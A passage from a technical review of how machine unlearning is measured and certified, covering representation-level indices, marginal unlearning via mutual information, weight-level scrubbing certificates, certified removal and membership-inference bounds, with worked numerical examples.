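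Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) have since run a different, independent test of SALUN in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and measured the share of other images from that class that lay closer to this average than to those of the retained classes. On CIFAR-10 the share was 93.2% after SALUN, 41.5% for a retrained model and 25.5% for a network with random weights. SALUN's accuracy on the forgotten class was zero at the output, so this result agrees with Jeon and colleagues' diagnosis. When Habbati and colleagues replaced the weights SALUN selects with an equal number chosen at random, the share barely changed (93.9%).

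On CIFAR-100 the gap disappeared, with recovery at 25.5% for both SALUN and the retrained model and 22.4% for the untrained network, whereas Jeon and colleagues' index for SALUN on that dataset is 0.529. Habbati and colleagues warn against concluding that SALUN works as well as retraining on CIFAR-100. The dataset's classes resemble one another, so the test is noisy, and a model can partly recognise a class it has never seen. *RULER* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with one of its own representation-level scores. Within each dataset, the score's distribution was similar for four unlearning methods and a reference model, and *RULER* attributes the deviations from the neutral value to the geometry of the features.

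Other researchers have nonetheless moved towards tests of this kind. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) trains linear classifiers on the features and treats membership inference as irrelevant to forgetting a class. *Erase at the Core* (2026) uses the absolute value of the same index, so over-unlearning counts against a method as much as under-unlearning. It also checks whether the features still work on three other image datasets.

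These checks are needed because a model can score low by losing features in general. A network with random weights scores −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues present these figures as a success, because an untrained network holds no information about the forget set. They also warn against using the index alone. On ImageNet, retraining only the last ten layers gives a score of −0.051, which looks nearly perfect, but test accuracy is 65.78%, about ten points below full retraining.

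### Reference models and random records

The index requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a developer without one can substitute another model that has plausibly forgotten the data. The ranking of methods stays the same, provided that the substitute has less source information than the original model, because changing the reference only shifts and stretches the scale. But the shift moves the zero point. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB scores −0.056 (slight over-unlearning) against the retrained model and 0.217 against a model whose last ten layers were retrained. COLA's score rises from 0.010 to 0.266. A developer using a substitute can therefore tell which of two methods removed more, but not whether either removed enough.

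Deletion requests usually concern scattered records rather than a whole class. Jeon and colleagues abandon B for these requests because the records span all classes and make up only a small part of each. The index could also fail when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The original model has trained on the forgotten and retained images in the same way, so its features barely indicate which set an image came from. The retrained model has trained only on the retained images, and its features may well differ between the two sets. Source information could then be no higher before unlearning than after retraining, which would make the denominator of the index zero or negative.

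The version for random records replaces B with the class label Y and uses only the forget set. It compares I(Z;Y) in the unlearned, retrained and original models, on the reasoning that the original model learned these images' labels and the retrained model did not. I(Z;Y) measures how well the features predict a forgotten image's label, not its source. A good model should be able to infer that label without having trained on the image, so only the excess over the retrained model counts as memory.

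Jeon and colleagues tested this version by forgetting 500 images from each class of CIFAR-10. SALUN scored 0.861, fine-tuning −0.069, and random labelling 0.084. A variant of COLA, which gives each forgotten image its second most likely label before the collapse phase, scored 0.024. The membership attack labelled 75.12% of the forgotten images as training data for the retrained model but only 22.47% after random labelling. A score near zero on this version therefore doesn't imply that a membership attack would give similar results for the model and a retrained one. Head distillation came within 2.4 points of the retrained model on the attack but again scored 1.000 on the index.

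### Marginal unlearning

Xu and Strohmer define forgetting through a game. A fair coin decides whether an auditor draws an input from the retain set alone or from a mixture of both sets, in which a fraction α of the draws come from the forget set. The fraction should reflect the forget set's share of the data. The model processes the input, and an observer sees the output, G, which may be a prediction or a representation. Let B′ be 0 for the retain set and 1 for the mixture. A model satisfies ε-marginal unlearning if, for every set D of outputs,

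|ln [ P(B′ = 1 | G ∈ D) / P(B′ = 0 | G ∈ D) ]| ≤ ε.

This condition is worst-case because it covers even rare outputs. The odds start at 1 to 1, and no output may move them beyond e^ε to 1 in either direction. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.72 to 1, so the observer can never be more than 73% sure. With ε = 0, G and B′ are independent.

The worst case is hard to check or to train for, so Xu and Strohmer relax it to an average:

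I(G;B′) ≤ μ.

They also require the model's loss on retained data to be within a chosen margin of the best achievable, which rules out a model that gives everyone the same answer. They chose mutual information over a one-way KL divergence partly for stability, since I(G;B′) can't exceed ln 2, whereas the KL divergence between the two output distributions can be infinite if they don't overlap.

A bound on the average still limits how often the odds can move far. Let q be the probability that the observer should assign to the mixture after seeing the output. Before seeing it, the probability is ½, and I(G;B′) is the average KL divergence of (q, 1 − q) from (½, ½). By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |2q − 1| is then at most √(2μ). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds t with probability at most m/t. The log odds lie within ±ε exactly when |2q − 1|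 ≤ tanh(ε/2), so

P(log odds within ±ε) ≥ 1 − √(2μ)/tanh(ε/2).

For μ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the fraction is 0.141/0.462, or 0.306, so the bound covers at least 69% of outputs. Covering 95% would require μ below 0.0003. The bound can be tightened because Pinsker's inequality also limits the average of (2q − 1)² to at most 2μ. Applying Markov's inequality to that square replaces 0.306 with its own square, 0.094, so the same μ guarantees coverage of about 91% of outputs.

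If the forget set is 1% of the data, forgotten inputs supply only 1% of the mixture and 0.5% of all the outputs in the game. Every one of those outputs could therefore fall among the 31% (or the 9%) that the guarantee does not cover.

Mutual information is barely sensitive to such a small forget set. The worst possible model gives forgotten inputs outputs that it never gives to any other input. Even for this model, I(G;B′) is only 0.0035 nats when α = 0.01, so every model satisfies μ = 0.01, including the original. This model does fail the worst-case definition, because some of its outputs prove that the draw came from the mixture. But that definition also dilutes the comparison. With ε = 1, it allows outputs that are up to about 170 times more likely for forgotten inputs than for retained ones. The dilution grows as the forget set shrinks, and is most severe for a single record.

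### Training with the penalty

To apply the idea, Xu and Strohmer start from the original model and minimise

(1 − λ) · (loss on the retain set) + λ · I(G;B′).

Their first experiment shows what the second term does. The retained data are numbers spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the forgotten data cluster around 0. They first train a small network so that its outputs on retained data have a bump near 0, as though it had learned the forget set. Training with the penalty flattens the bump and gives forgotten inputs the same spread of outputs as retained ones. Two rival methods, which only push forgotten outputs away from their original values, tend to pile them up elsewhere, such as at the ends of the interval. An advantage of source information as a training target is that it specifies what should replace the forgotten behaviour.

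The second experiment removed 99.5% of the 3s from MNIST's training images. Accuracy on the forgotten 3s moved from the original model's level towards the retrained model's. It stayed closer to the retrained model's than it did with the two competing methods, and it varied less across five splits of the data and across settings of the trade-off.

The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, though. Xu and Strohmer replaced I(G;B′) with a simpler quantity that compares only the average class probabilities on the two sides of the game, and they say it is not the full mutual information. Suppose a model is certain about every retained image, half of them cats and half dogs, and gives every forgotten image a 50% chance of being either. The averages are identical, so the substitute is zero, but a single output reveals whether the image was retained or forgotten. The substitute equals the information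 about the source in a label drawn at random from the model's prediction, so by the data-processing inequality it can't exceed I(G;B′). Training also stopped once the substitute had fallen by 15% on held-out data, so the good match with retraining didn't require the information about the source to be near zero.

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025), a companion paper, applies the same penalty to language models. It aims to remove only the forget set's unique contribution and keep whatever the retain set also supports. It likewise derives a limit on how detectable the forget set can be.

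### The link to retraining

Xu and Strohmer prove a theorem that connects their definition to the usual standard. It bounds the total variation between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models when the inputs come from the mixture. The proof goes from one model to the other in three steps and adds up the distances:

TV ≤ √(2μ) + √½ (√δ + √δ_r) + TV_r.

The first term bounds the difference between the unlearned model's outputs on the mixture and on the retain set. It follows from Pinsker's inequality and equals 0.141 when μ = 0.01.

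The second term accounts for the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on retained inputs. The two models' regrets, δ and δ_r, are the average KL divergence between the true label distribution and each model's predictions. If both models predict nearly as well as possible, their predictions are close to the true distribution and therefore to each other. With regrets of 0.01 each, this term is also 0.141.

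The last term, TV_r, is the distance between the retrained model's outputs on the retain set and on the mixture. Xu and Strohmer leave it as it is, because it depends on how the retrained model generalises to data it wasn't trained on. It can't exceed α, because only a fraction α of the mixture comes from outside the retain set.

With α = 0.01, the three terms add up to at most 0.29, a weak result for a forget set that supplies 1% of the inputs. The first term, like the last, is at most α, because any model's outputs on the mixture and on the retain set differ by at most α. The mutual-information bound is tighter than this only if √(2μ) < α, which for a 1% forget set means μ below 0.00005 nats. Above that, anything the theorem guarantees would also hold for an original model with the same regret on retained data. The theorem is more informative when the forget set is a large part of the data.

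The main attraction of marginal unlearning, according to Xu and Strohmer, is that someone can audit it without a retrained model. They argue that the usual standard fails here because nobody outside the company sees the retrained model, and training is random. A developer who may choose fresh randomness for each check could, in principle, produce outputs that pass without having deleted anything. An audit of I(G;B′) needs only the released model and samples from the two sets. (It does mean that somebody must keep the forgotten data, or a sample of them, for the audit.)

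The claim holds for the definition but only partly for the theorem. The regret δ_r and the distance TV_r are both properties of the retrained model. An auditor can therefore conclude that the released model resembles the retrained one only by assuming that δ_r is small and either estimating TV_r or settling for α.

Doing without a retrained model as the reference also changes what counts as success. Suppose the retain set is half cats and half dogs, the forget set is all cats, and α is 0.1. A retrained classifier that labels every image correctly says "cat" for 50% of the retain set and 55% of the mixture, so it satisfies marginal unlearning only for ε of about 0.105 or more. To reach ε = 0, it would have to label half of the forgotten cats as dogs. Xu and Strohmer use a lemma to argue that a well-behaved retrained model would meet their definition. The lemma proves that if a model fails,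 its outputs must change with its inputs faster than a certain rate, but that rate can be low enough for an ordinary model to exceed it. Jeon and colleagues' index avoids this problem by giving the retrained model a score of zero, whatever its source information, but it requires training that model or finding a credible substitute.

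## The view that the guarantee must concern the trained weights

A person who asks a developer to delete a record wants to undo its use in training, which changed the model's weights. Input information and source information are both defined for fixed weights, so neither measures that change by itself. Supporters of a third view therefore compare the weights directly. They hold that forgetting succeeds if the weights after unlearning could just as well have come from training without the record.

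Golatkar and colleagues gave this view its information-theoretic form. They chose the weights partly for security. Anyone who holds the weights can compute every representation and prediction, and nobody knows how much an attacker could recover from outputs alone. A guarantee that covers the weights protects against both attackers who hold them and attackers who see only outputs.

### Scrubbing and its certificate

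Golatkar and colleagues call their unlearning step a scrubbing function, S. It takes the trained weights W, may consult the forget set, and returns altered weights, usually with some random noise. A second function, S₀, acts on the weights of the retrained model. If D is the full dataset, D_r the retain set and f whatever an attacker computes from the weights, scrubbing is perfect against f when

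KL(P(f(S(W)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(W)) | D_r)) = 0.

S₀ is the certificate because it shows that someone who never had the forget set could have produced the same distribution of results, so S₀ must not depend on the forget set. If S₀ could use the forget set, S could leave the weights unchanged, and S₀ could discard the retrained model and train a new one on all of D. The divergence would be zero even though the developer had removed nothing.

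The definition also has a trivial solution, in which both functions return the same constant weights. Golatkar and colleagues guard against it by minimising the loss on the retain set plus a multiple of the divergence.

A proposition links the divergence to mutual information. Let A be anything an attacker wants to learn about the forget set, such as whether it contains a certain face. Treat the forget set as random and the retain set as fixed. Then

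I(A; f(S(W))) ≤ E KL(P(f(S(W)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(W)) | D_r)),

where E is the average over possible forget sets. A affects the weights only through the forget set, so by the data-processing inequality f(S(W)) reveals no more about A than about the forget set itself. That information is the average divergence between the distribution of f(S(W)) for a given forget set and its distribution over all forget sets. The second distribution is unknown. Putting the certificate's distribution in its place can only raise the average, by the same argument that bounded I(Z;X) with a convenient r(z). The argument needs a single reference distribution for all forget sets, which is another reason why S₀ can't depend on them.

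The bound covers an attacker who already knows every other record, because the retain set is fixed. But the right-hand side is an average, so it can be small even when the divergence for one record is large.

The attacker may choose any f. A lemma deals with this: for every f, the divergence between the results is at most the divergence between the weights,

KL(P(S(W) | D) ‖ P(S₀(W) | D_r)).

This is the data-processing inequality again, in a version for KL divergence, and it leaves the developer with one quantity to bound.

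That quantity is still out of reach, since nobody can write down the distribution of a neural network's trained weights. Golatkar and colleagues get round this by comparing runs that share a random seed. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between the two overall distributions is at most the average, over seeds, of the divergence for each seed. Once the seed is fixed, training is deterministic and only the added noise is random. Suppose S moves the trained weights w to h(w) and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, and S₀ adds the same kind of noise to the retrained weights w′. Then

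KL ≤ E ‖h(w) − w′‖² / (2σ²).

A developer can lower this bound by moving the weights closer to w′, adding more noise, or both. The bound is useful only if training is stable, meaning that two runs with the same seed and nearly the same data end with similar weights.

### A noisy mean

The formula is easiest to see when the "model" is a single number. Suppose an organisation publishes the mean of 100 numbers, and one person's number is 10 above the mean of the other 99. Removing it shifts the mean by 0.1. If the organisation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before publishing, the divergence between the results with and without this person is

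0.1² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.5 nats.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most √(0.5/2) = 0.5, so an attacker who knows the other 99 numbers and must guess whether the published mean included the hundredth is right at most 75% of the time. The exact maximum for two Gaussians is about 69%, which the attacker achieves by picking whichever mean is nearer to the published value. With a noise level of 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.02 nats, Pinsker's limit to 55%, and the exact maximum to 54%.

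How well a record is protected depends on its value. A number equal to the mean of the others does not change the mean, so its presence cannot be detected. A number 100 above that mean shifts the result by 1, which gives a divergence of 2 nats even with the larger noise. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on the attacker's accuracy, and the attacker is right 84% of the time. To guarantee protection for everyone, the organisation has to limit how far any one record can move the result.

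For a mean or a sum, subtraction deletes the record exactly, so h(w) = w′ and the divergence is zero without any noise. In a neural network, noise has to mask any influence of the record that the update doesn't remove.

### Scrubbing a neural network

Golatkar and colleagues did find an exact formula for one idealised case, in which the loss is quadratic and training follows its slope continuously. When such training has converged, the formula reduces to a Newton step,

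h(w) = w − B⁻¹ ∇L(w),

where L is the loss on the retain set, ∇L its gradient, and B its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A Newton step jumps straight to the bottom of a quadratic bowl. For deep networks the Hessian is too expensive to compute, and the cheap approximation that Golatkar and colleagues tried was too poor for a full step. Their practical method therefore leaves the weights where they are and only adds noise, with most of it on weights that matter little for the retain set.

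They tested scrubbing by using it to forget 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10. A retrained network misclassified 19.3% of these images, and the scrubbed network misclassified 23.3%. A network that had only continued training on the retain set classified all of them correctly. Scrubbing raised test error from 14.4% to 19.8%.

That behaviour is a fair match to retraining, but the computed upper limit on the remaining information was about 33,000 nats. Across two architectures and two datasets, the limit ranged from 2,600 to 458,000 nats. Limits this large don't rule out any attack. Golatkar and colleagues also computed them from one random seed instead of averaging over seeds, and the limits don't apply to data from an earlier pretraining stage. The theory worked better for a small logistic regression, a linear classifier that the researchers could train 100 times to estimate the two distributions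 directly. Scrubbing brought the divergence between those distributions below 1 nat.

### Other certificates for weights

*A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) defines an algorithm as achieving ε-certified unlearning if the KL divergence from the distribution of unlearned weights to the distribution of retrained weights is at most ε. The distribution of unlearned weights is an average over all the models that training might have produced, but a developer has only one. The paper therefore also states a stronger condition, which applies the same limit to each possible trained model separately. The definition assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, but it requires retraining to be random. If retraining always gave the same weights, the divergence would be infinite for any unlearned model that differed from them.

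They also show that Golatkar and colleagues' objective is an upper bound on the unlearned model's average loss on new data. This is a reason to expect a usable model, but the bound contains a constant that they don't evaluate.

In Bayesian models, the randomness comes from uncertainty about the right weights. Training produces a posterior, a distribution that says how plausible each setting of the weights is in light of the data. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, start from the fact that Bayes' rule can run backwards:

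p(w | D_r) ∝ p(w | D) / p(D_f | w),

where D_f is the forget set. Take a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads, a uniform prior, and a record of seven heads and three tails. The posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. To delete one head, divide by θ. The result, θ⁶(1 − θ)³, is exactly the posterior for six heads and three tails.

Few models allow such a tidy division. Nguyen and colleagues instead search for a distribution q that minimises

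U = E ln p(D_f | w) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D)),

with the average taken over w drawn from q. The first term makes the forgotten data unlikely, and the second keeps q near the old posterior. They prove that

U = KL(q ‖ p(w | D_r)) + ln p(D_f | D_r).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so minimising U also minimises the divergence from the retrained posterior. But that term is usually unknown, so the remaining divergence can't be calculated from U, and the method can rank two candidates but not certify either of them.

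It also assumes the exact posterior on the full data. Developers usually have an approximation, which tends to be least accurate for weights to which it assigns low probability. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the likelihood at such weights put a huge share of the probability on extreme parameter values, so they restrict unlearning to weights that have high enough probability under the approximation. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) points out that, with an approximate posterior, the optimisation target is not guaranteed to be close to the retrained posterior.

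*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) bounds likelihood ratios instead of an average. Its ε-certified removal is (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0, so the ratio always stays between e^−ε and e^ε. A looser version allows a positive δ.

The strict version implies a KL certificate, because an average log ratio can't exceed the largest one. A KL certificate doesn't imply the strict version. In the example of the mean, a noise level of 0.5 gives a divergence of only 0.02 nats, but a sufficiently extreme published value can make the ratio arbitrarily large, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. With ε = 1, a δ of about two in a hundred million is enough at that noise level, but at a noise level of 0.1 it has to be 0.13. An (ε, δ) guarantee with δ above zero doesn't imply any KL limit either, since an event of probability δ might reveal everything.

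Guo and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough for the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones. Suppose each training record has a feature that no other record has, and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) keeps the weights of unused features at exactly zero. If the model is retrained without a record, the weight for that record's feature is zero. If unlearning leaves it at 0.001, the two sets of weights are very close, but anyone who inspects the unlearned weights can tell that the record was in the training data.

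Their method combines a Newton step with noise. The step removes most of the record's influence but leaves a small gradient, whose direction could still reveal the record. To hide it, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training. The proof requires a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), enough regularisation to make the lowest point unique, inputs of bounded size, and a second derivative that doesn't change too fast. For logistic regression with a regularisation strength of 0.01, the leftover gradient is at most 1 with about 10,000 training records and at most 0.01 with about a million. In the worst case, this gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions. For least-squares regression, the loss is quadratic, so the step is exact and requires no noise.

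Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the distribution of trained models. A model trained this way already satisfies certified removal, so the developer doesn't need to change it after a deletion request. Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose substantial accuracy, and they see certified removal as a compromise between differential privacy and full retraining.

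### Deep networks in 2025 and 2026

The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so most attempts to certify unlearning in deep networks have needed extra assumptions. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) first estimates the retrained weights, then adds enough noise to cover the error of the estimate. Newton steps are a common way to make the estimate. According to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods of this kind use regularisation to make the loss convex near the trained weights, and the computation needed for the Hessian remains a drawback. Their estimates also become less accurate when the forget set isn't a random sample of the training data, as when one user deletes everything they uploaded.

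High dimensionality causes problems even when the loss is convex. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that deleting even one record with a single Newton step requires so much noise that the rest of the model is corrupted. A second step considerably reduces the noise needed.

In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) certify unlearning without assumptions about the loss. They point out that earlier certificates for non-convex models all require a smooth loss, which rules out many common networks, and that some also require a unique minimum. Their method first shrinks the weight vector to a length of at most C₀, then fine-tunes on the retain set for T steps. Each step clips the gradient to a length of at most C₁, multiplies it by the learning rate γ, and adds Gaussian noise to the weights.

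To see why this works, imagine the same procedure starting from the original model and from the retrained one. The shrinking puts the two starting points within 2C₀ of each other. Both runs use only retained data, the clipping limits how far the gradients can drive them apart, and the noise gradually hides the difference that remains. Without regularisation, the noise in each step must have variance

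σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of about 9.7C₀ for each weight, although the whole weight vector has a length of at most C₀. If the noise is spread over 1,000 steps with γ = C₀/(C₁T), the formula gives 0.64C₀ per step. Koloskova and colleagues emphasise that the per-step figure tends to zero as T grows.

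The total noise doesn't shrink, however. Independent noise from 1,000 such steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 20C₀ per weight, while the clipped gradients together can move the weight vector by at most C₀. (In practice Koloskova and colleagues calculate the required noise more precisely.) A developer can then train on the retain set without noise. By the data-processing inequality this doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the more the noise has destroyed, the closer this training is to starting again. Koloskova and colleagues report better results than existing baselines. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) aims to reduce the remaining loss of accuracy by adding noise to one block of weights at a time, with a certificate that still doesn't assume convexity. Noisy fine-tuning is now the usual approach for non-convex models,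 according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

Even a sound proof assumes exact arithmetic, but developers release weights that software has rounded. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the weights that developers are about to release. Rounding matters most when deletions arrive one after another, because the service updates its stored statistics each time and they drift from the true statistics of the retain set. The weights can then satisfy the stored equations exactly and still be too far from the retrained solution. Applying these checks to four published unlearning methods changed some decisions about whether to release a model.

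Their check produces a proved limit C on the distance between the released weights and the exact retrained ones. A small distance doesn't hide a record by itself, as Guo and colleagues' example shows. But if the developer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the same limit gives a divergence of at most C²/(2σ²), just as for the mean. The method applies to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and other strongly convex models. One experiment used it for the final layer on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters. The certificate doesn't cover the frozen part, so if that part was also trained on the deleted record, anything it memorized from the record remains.

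### Influence as information gained

Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, also ask what training left behind, but to design an unlearning method instead of a certificate. They measure a record's influence by how much information the model gained from it. One picture of a black cat in a dataset of a million black cats and a million white dogs adds almost no information, so unlearning it should barely change the model. An unusual record, which the model couldn't have inferred from neighbouring records, adds a lot.

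They can't measure this gain directly, because they assume that the developer has only the model and the forget set. As a stand-in they use how sharply the model's output changes around the record. Their method, JiT, adds random noise ξ to a forgotten input x and trains the model f to reduce the average of

‖f(x) − f(x + ξ)‖ / ‖ξ‖.

The training has little effect where the model's output is already flat. Near a decision boundary, it moves the boundary towards the record and makes the model less certain about the record.

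The results vary by task. In a test of forgetting one celebrity's face, accuracy on that person fell from 93.9% to 1.9%, and accuracy on the other faces fell from 94.0% to 91.4%. After a larger model was made to forget the "rocket" class of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on rockets was still 51.9%, compared with 0% after retraining. For 100 random images from CIFAR-10, a membership attack scored 78.9 on a retrained model, 70.1 on the original and 64.2 after JiT, so JiT moved the score further from the retrained model's.

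Foster and colleagues say that JiT is not certified and that an organisation could wrongly believe it had removed someone's influence. They use information gain to motivate the loss but never estimate or bound that gain, and they leave guarantees to future work.

### What a model must remember in order to forget

JiT uses only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that no method limited to these inputs can match retraining for every learning algorithm. One of their examples is a learner that takes labelled points on a line and returns the position of the leftmost positive one. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 10 and 20, and another has them at 10 and 90. Both produce the model "10". If the owner of the point at 10 asks for deletion, retraining gives 20 for the first dataset and 90 for the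 second. The unlearning algorithm receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so whatever it returns will be wrong for at least one of them.

The gap between the two retrained models can be arbitrarily large for the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier. When it is, no forget-only method with useful outputs can keep the divergence within a fixed limit, even for single deletions.

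The solution is for the model to store more than it needs for prediction, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much. Let n be the number of training points, N the number of possible positions, and m the largest deletion that the model must support, with n at least 2m. For a suitable distribution of datasets, the ordinary threshold contains ln(N/n) nats of information about the training data, while a model that supports exact forget-only unlearning must contain at least m ln(N/n). With 1,000 points, 100,000 positions and deletions of up to ten points, that is 46 nats instead of 4.6. The proof considers m different requests, each of which would expose a new threshold. The stored model must determine all m answers, so their information adds up. If unlearning only has to be approximate, the permitted error lowers this bound by an amount given by Fano's inequality.

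The contrast is starker in ridge regression, for which Radić and colleagues construct datasets whose fitted coefficients are always zero and so contain no information about the data. Exactly unlearning single records would still require (n/8) ln 3 nats of information, or about 110 for 800 records. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' exact formula for least squares, because their Newton step uses the Hessian, which summarises the retained records. The necessary information must be in the model, in saved statistics or in the retained data. In the threshold example, that information is about the people who did not ask for deletion.

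These are worst-case results on specially constructed data, so forget-only methods may still succeed on easy requests. Radić and colleagues have not yet applied their bounds to modern neural networks.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) reviews two theorems about what accurate models retain, whether or not anyone plans for deletion. In 2020, Feldman proved that when data contain many rare cases, as natural data do, a learner must memorise some individual labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. In 2024, Attias and colleagues studied stochastic convex optimisation, a standard model of learning in which the loss is convex. They proved that if a learner is accurate on every data distribution, an attacker can identify members of its training set with few false alarms on at least one distribution.

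Levi and Dagan strengthen this from recognising training points to recovering them. In the simplest version, the attacker draws a list of candidates much longer than the training set but short enough to search, and runs the membership test on each. If the test almost never gives a false alarm, everything it flags is a real training point. For accurate learners in the convex setting, with training sets of the usual size, the attack recovers a constant fraction of the training data.

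Together these theorems suggest why the easiest certificate, a model so private that deletion requires no action, reduces accuracy. They don't show that an attacker could recover an ordinary training set, because the attacker in Levi and Dagan's proof designs the data distribution to suit the learner and knows its parameters.

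## Whether the measured quantity depends on the sample having been used in training

A measure of forgetting should have a different value depending on whether the model trained on the record. Computing input, source and weight information for an untrained network is a simple way to check whether they meet this requirement.

### An untrained encoder

Give a network random weights and show it n different images. Its activations are long lists of real numbers, and unless the network is very narrow, no two images produce exactly the same list. Anyone who knows the network can then tell from Z which image produced it, so H(X|Z) is zero. If the images are equally likely,

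I(Z;X) = H(X) = ln n.

For 1,000 images this is 6.91 nats, the largest value possible, although the network has not been trained on any of them. If a developer trains it on all 1,000 images, or on 999 of them, the input information will usually still be 6.91 nats. A high value is therefore not evidence that the network was trained on these images.

Adding noise to the encoder brings the mutual information below ln n, and it then depends on how far apart the codes are relative to the noise. Training changes those distances, but multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also moves the codes ten times further apart and raises the mutual information without any training.

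Zero mutual information with the input also doesn't show whether a sample was used in training. If an encoder ignores its input and always returns the pixels of one forgotten photograph, I(Z;X) is zero because Z never changes, yet a single query reveals the photograph. Almudévar and Ortega's method has a very mild version of this problem, because it moves forgotten records towards a mean that includes those records.

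Source information has a similar weakness when X ranges over a fixed list of images. If the code identifies the image, it also shows whether that image is on the deletion list. With 500 forgotten and 500 retained images, even an untrained encoder has the maximum source information, ln 2. Jeon and colleagues still got different estimates for trained and untrained networks, because the layers they train to make the estimate detect only differences that are easy to learn.

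The mutual information I(W;R) between the weights W and the deleted record R depends on whether R was used in training. Untrained random weights are independent of the data, so I(W;R) is zero. It is also zero for a model retrained without R, provided that R is independent of the retained records.

### Fano's inequality and membership attacks

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *An Extension of Fano's Inequality*, proposed mutual information between a network's inputs and its outputs or activations as a gauge of its exposure to membership inference. In their theorem, an attacker has N candidate records, an unknown subset D of which made up the training set. The attacker sees the model's outputs or activations, G, and answers yes or no for each candidate. Let V be the number of ways to make at most k mistakes in N answers. With information in bits, the probability of more than k mistakes is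 at least

(H(D) − I(D;G) − 1 − log₂ V) / (N − log₂ V).

The proof follows the same steps as Fano's. It first splits on whether the attacker made more than k mistakes, which takes at most one bit to specify. Only V membership lists remain possible if the attacker made k or fewer mistakes, and at most 2^N remain if the attacker made more.

Here D is a random training set, so I(D;G) measures how much the outputs reveal about which records trained the model, and is related to weight information. One of Jha and colleagues' examples assumes that I(D;G) is zero for an untrained network, which is correct when D is the training set. In their experiments, however, they estimate the mutual information between a network's inputs and the outputs or activations it computes from them, which can be at its maximum even for an untrained encoder.

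Their own figures show that the estimated quantity can't be I(D;G). For one CIFAR-10 model, the estimate was 2.01 nats, or 2.9 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with an even chance of having been in the training set, so that H(D) is 1,000 bits. If I(D;G) were 2.9 bits, the theorem would imply that any attacker has at least an 88% chance of getting more than 400 answers wrong. The attacks on that model actually succeeded with probability 0.82 or 0.83.

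Jha and colleagues also found that the estimates correlated strongly with attack success. Across four CIFAR-10 models, the estimate fell from 2.01 to 1.17 nats, while the success of one attack fell from 0.82 to 0.59. On three image datasets, the correlations were between 0.955 and 0.996. The estimate may therefore be a useful warning sign, but a few models per dataset are not enough to show that it measures membership. Overfitting could explain both trends if it both spreads a network's outputs further apart and makes the network treat training images differently from new ones.

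### What an accurate classifier must reveal

Nobody deploys an untrained encoder, and adding noise can change its score. A retrained model that classifies well poses a harder problem for a target of zero mutual information, because its representation must contain information about the inputs no matter how much noise the encoder adds.

Take any classifier that reads Z and gives each label y a probability q(y|z). Its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(Y|Z). This exceeds H(Y|Z) by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of labels given Z and the classifier's. Since KL divergence is never negative,

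H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).

The encoder sees the image but not its label, so Y → X → Z is a Markov chain, as *CRFU* also notes for its own models. By the data-processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X). Together these give the label-information bound:

H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X).

Fano's inequality gives a version for accuracy. Suppose that the forgotten images come from ten equally common classes and that a classifier reading Z labels 95% of them correctly. Then

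H(Y|Z) ≤ H_b(0.05) + 0.05 ln 9 = 0.199 + 0.110 = 0.308 nats,

and H(Y) is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Hence I(Z;X) ≥ 1.99 nats.

When the forget set is a random sample, the forgotten images are new images to a retrained model. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) proves that the retrained model's expected accuracy on them equals its expected accuracy on the population they came from. A method that pushes forget-set accuracy towards zero therefore moves away from the retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves that a large gap between forget-set and test accuracy is unlikely when both sets are large.

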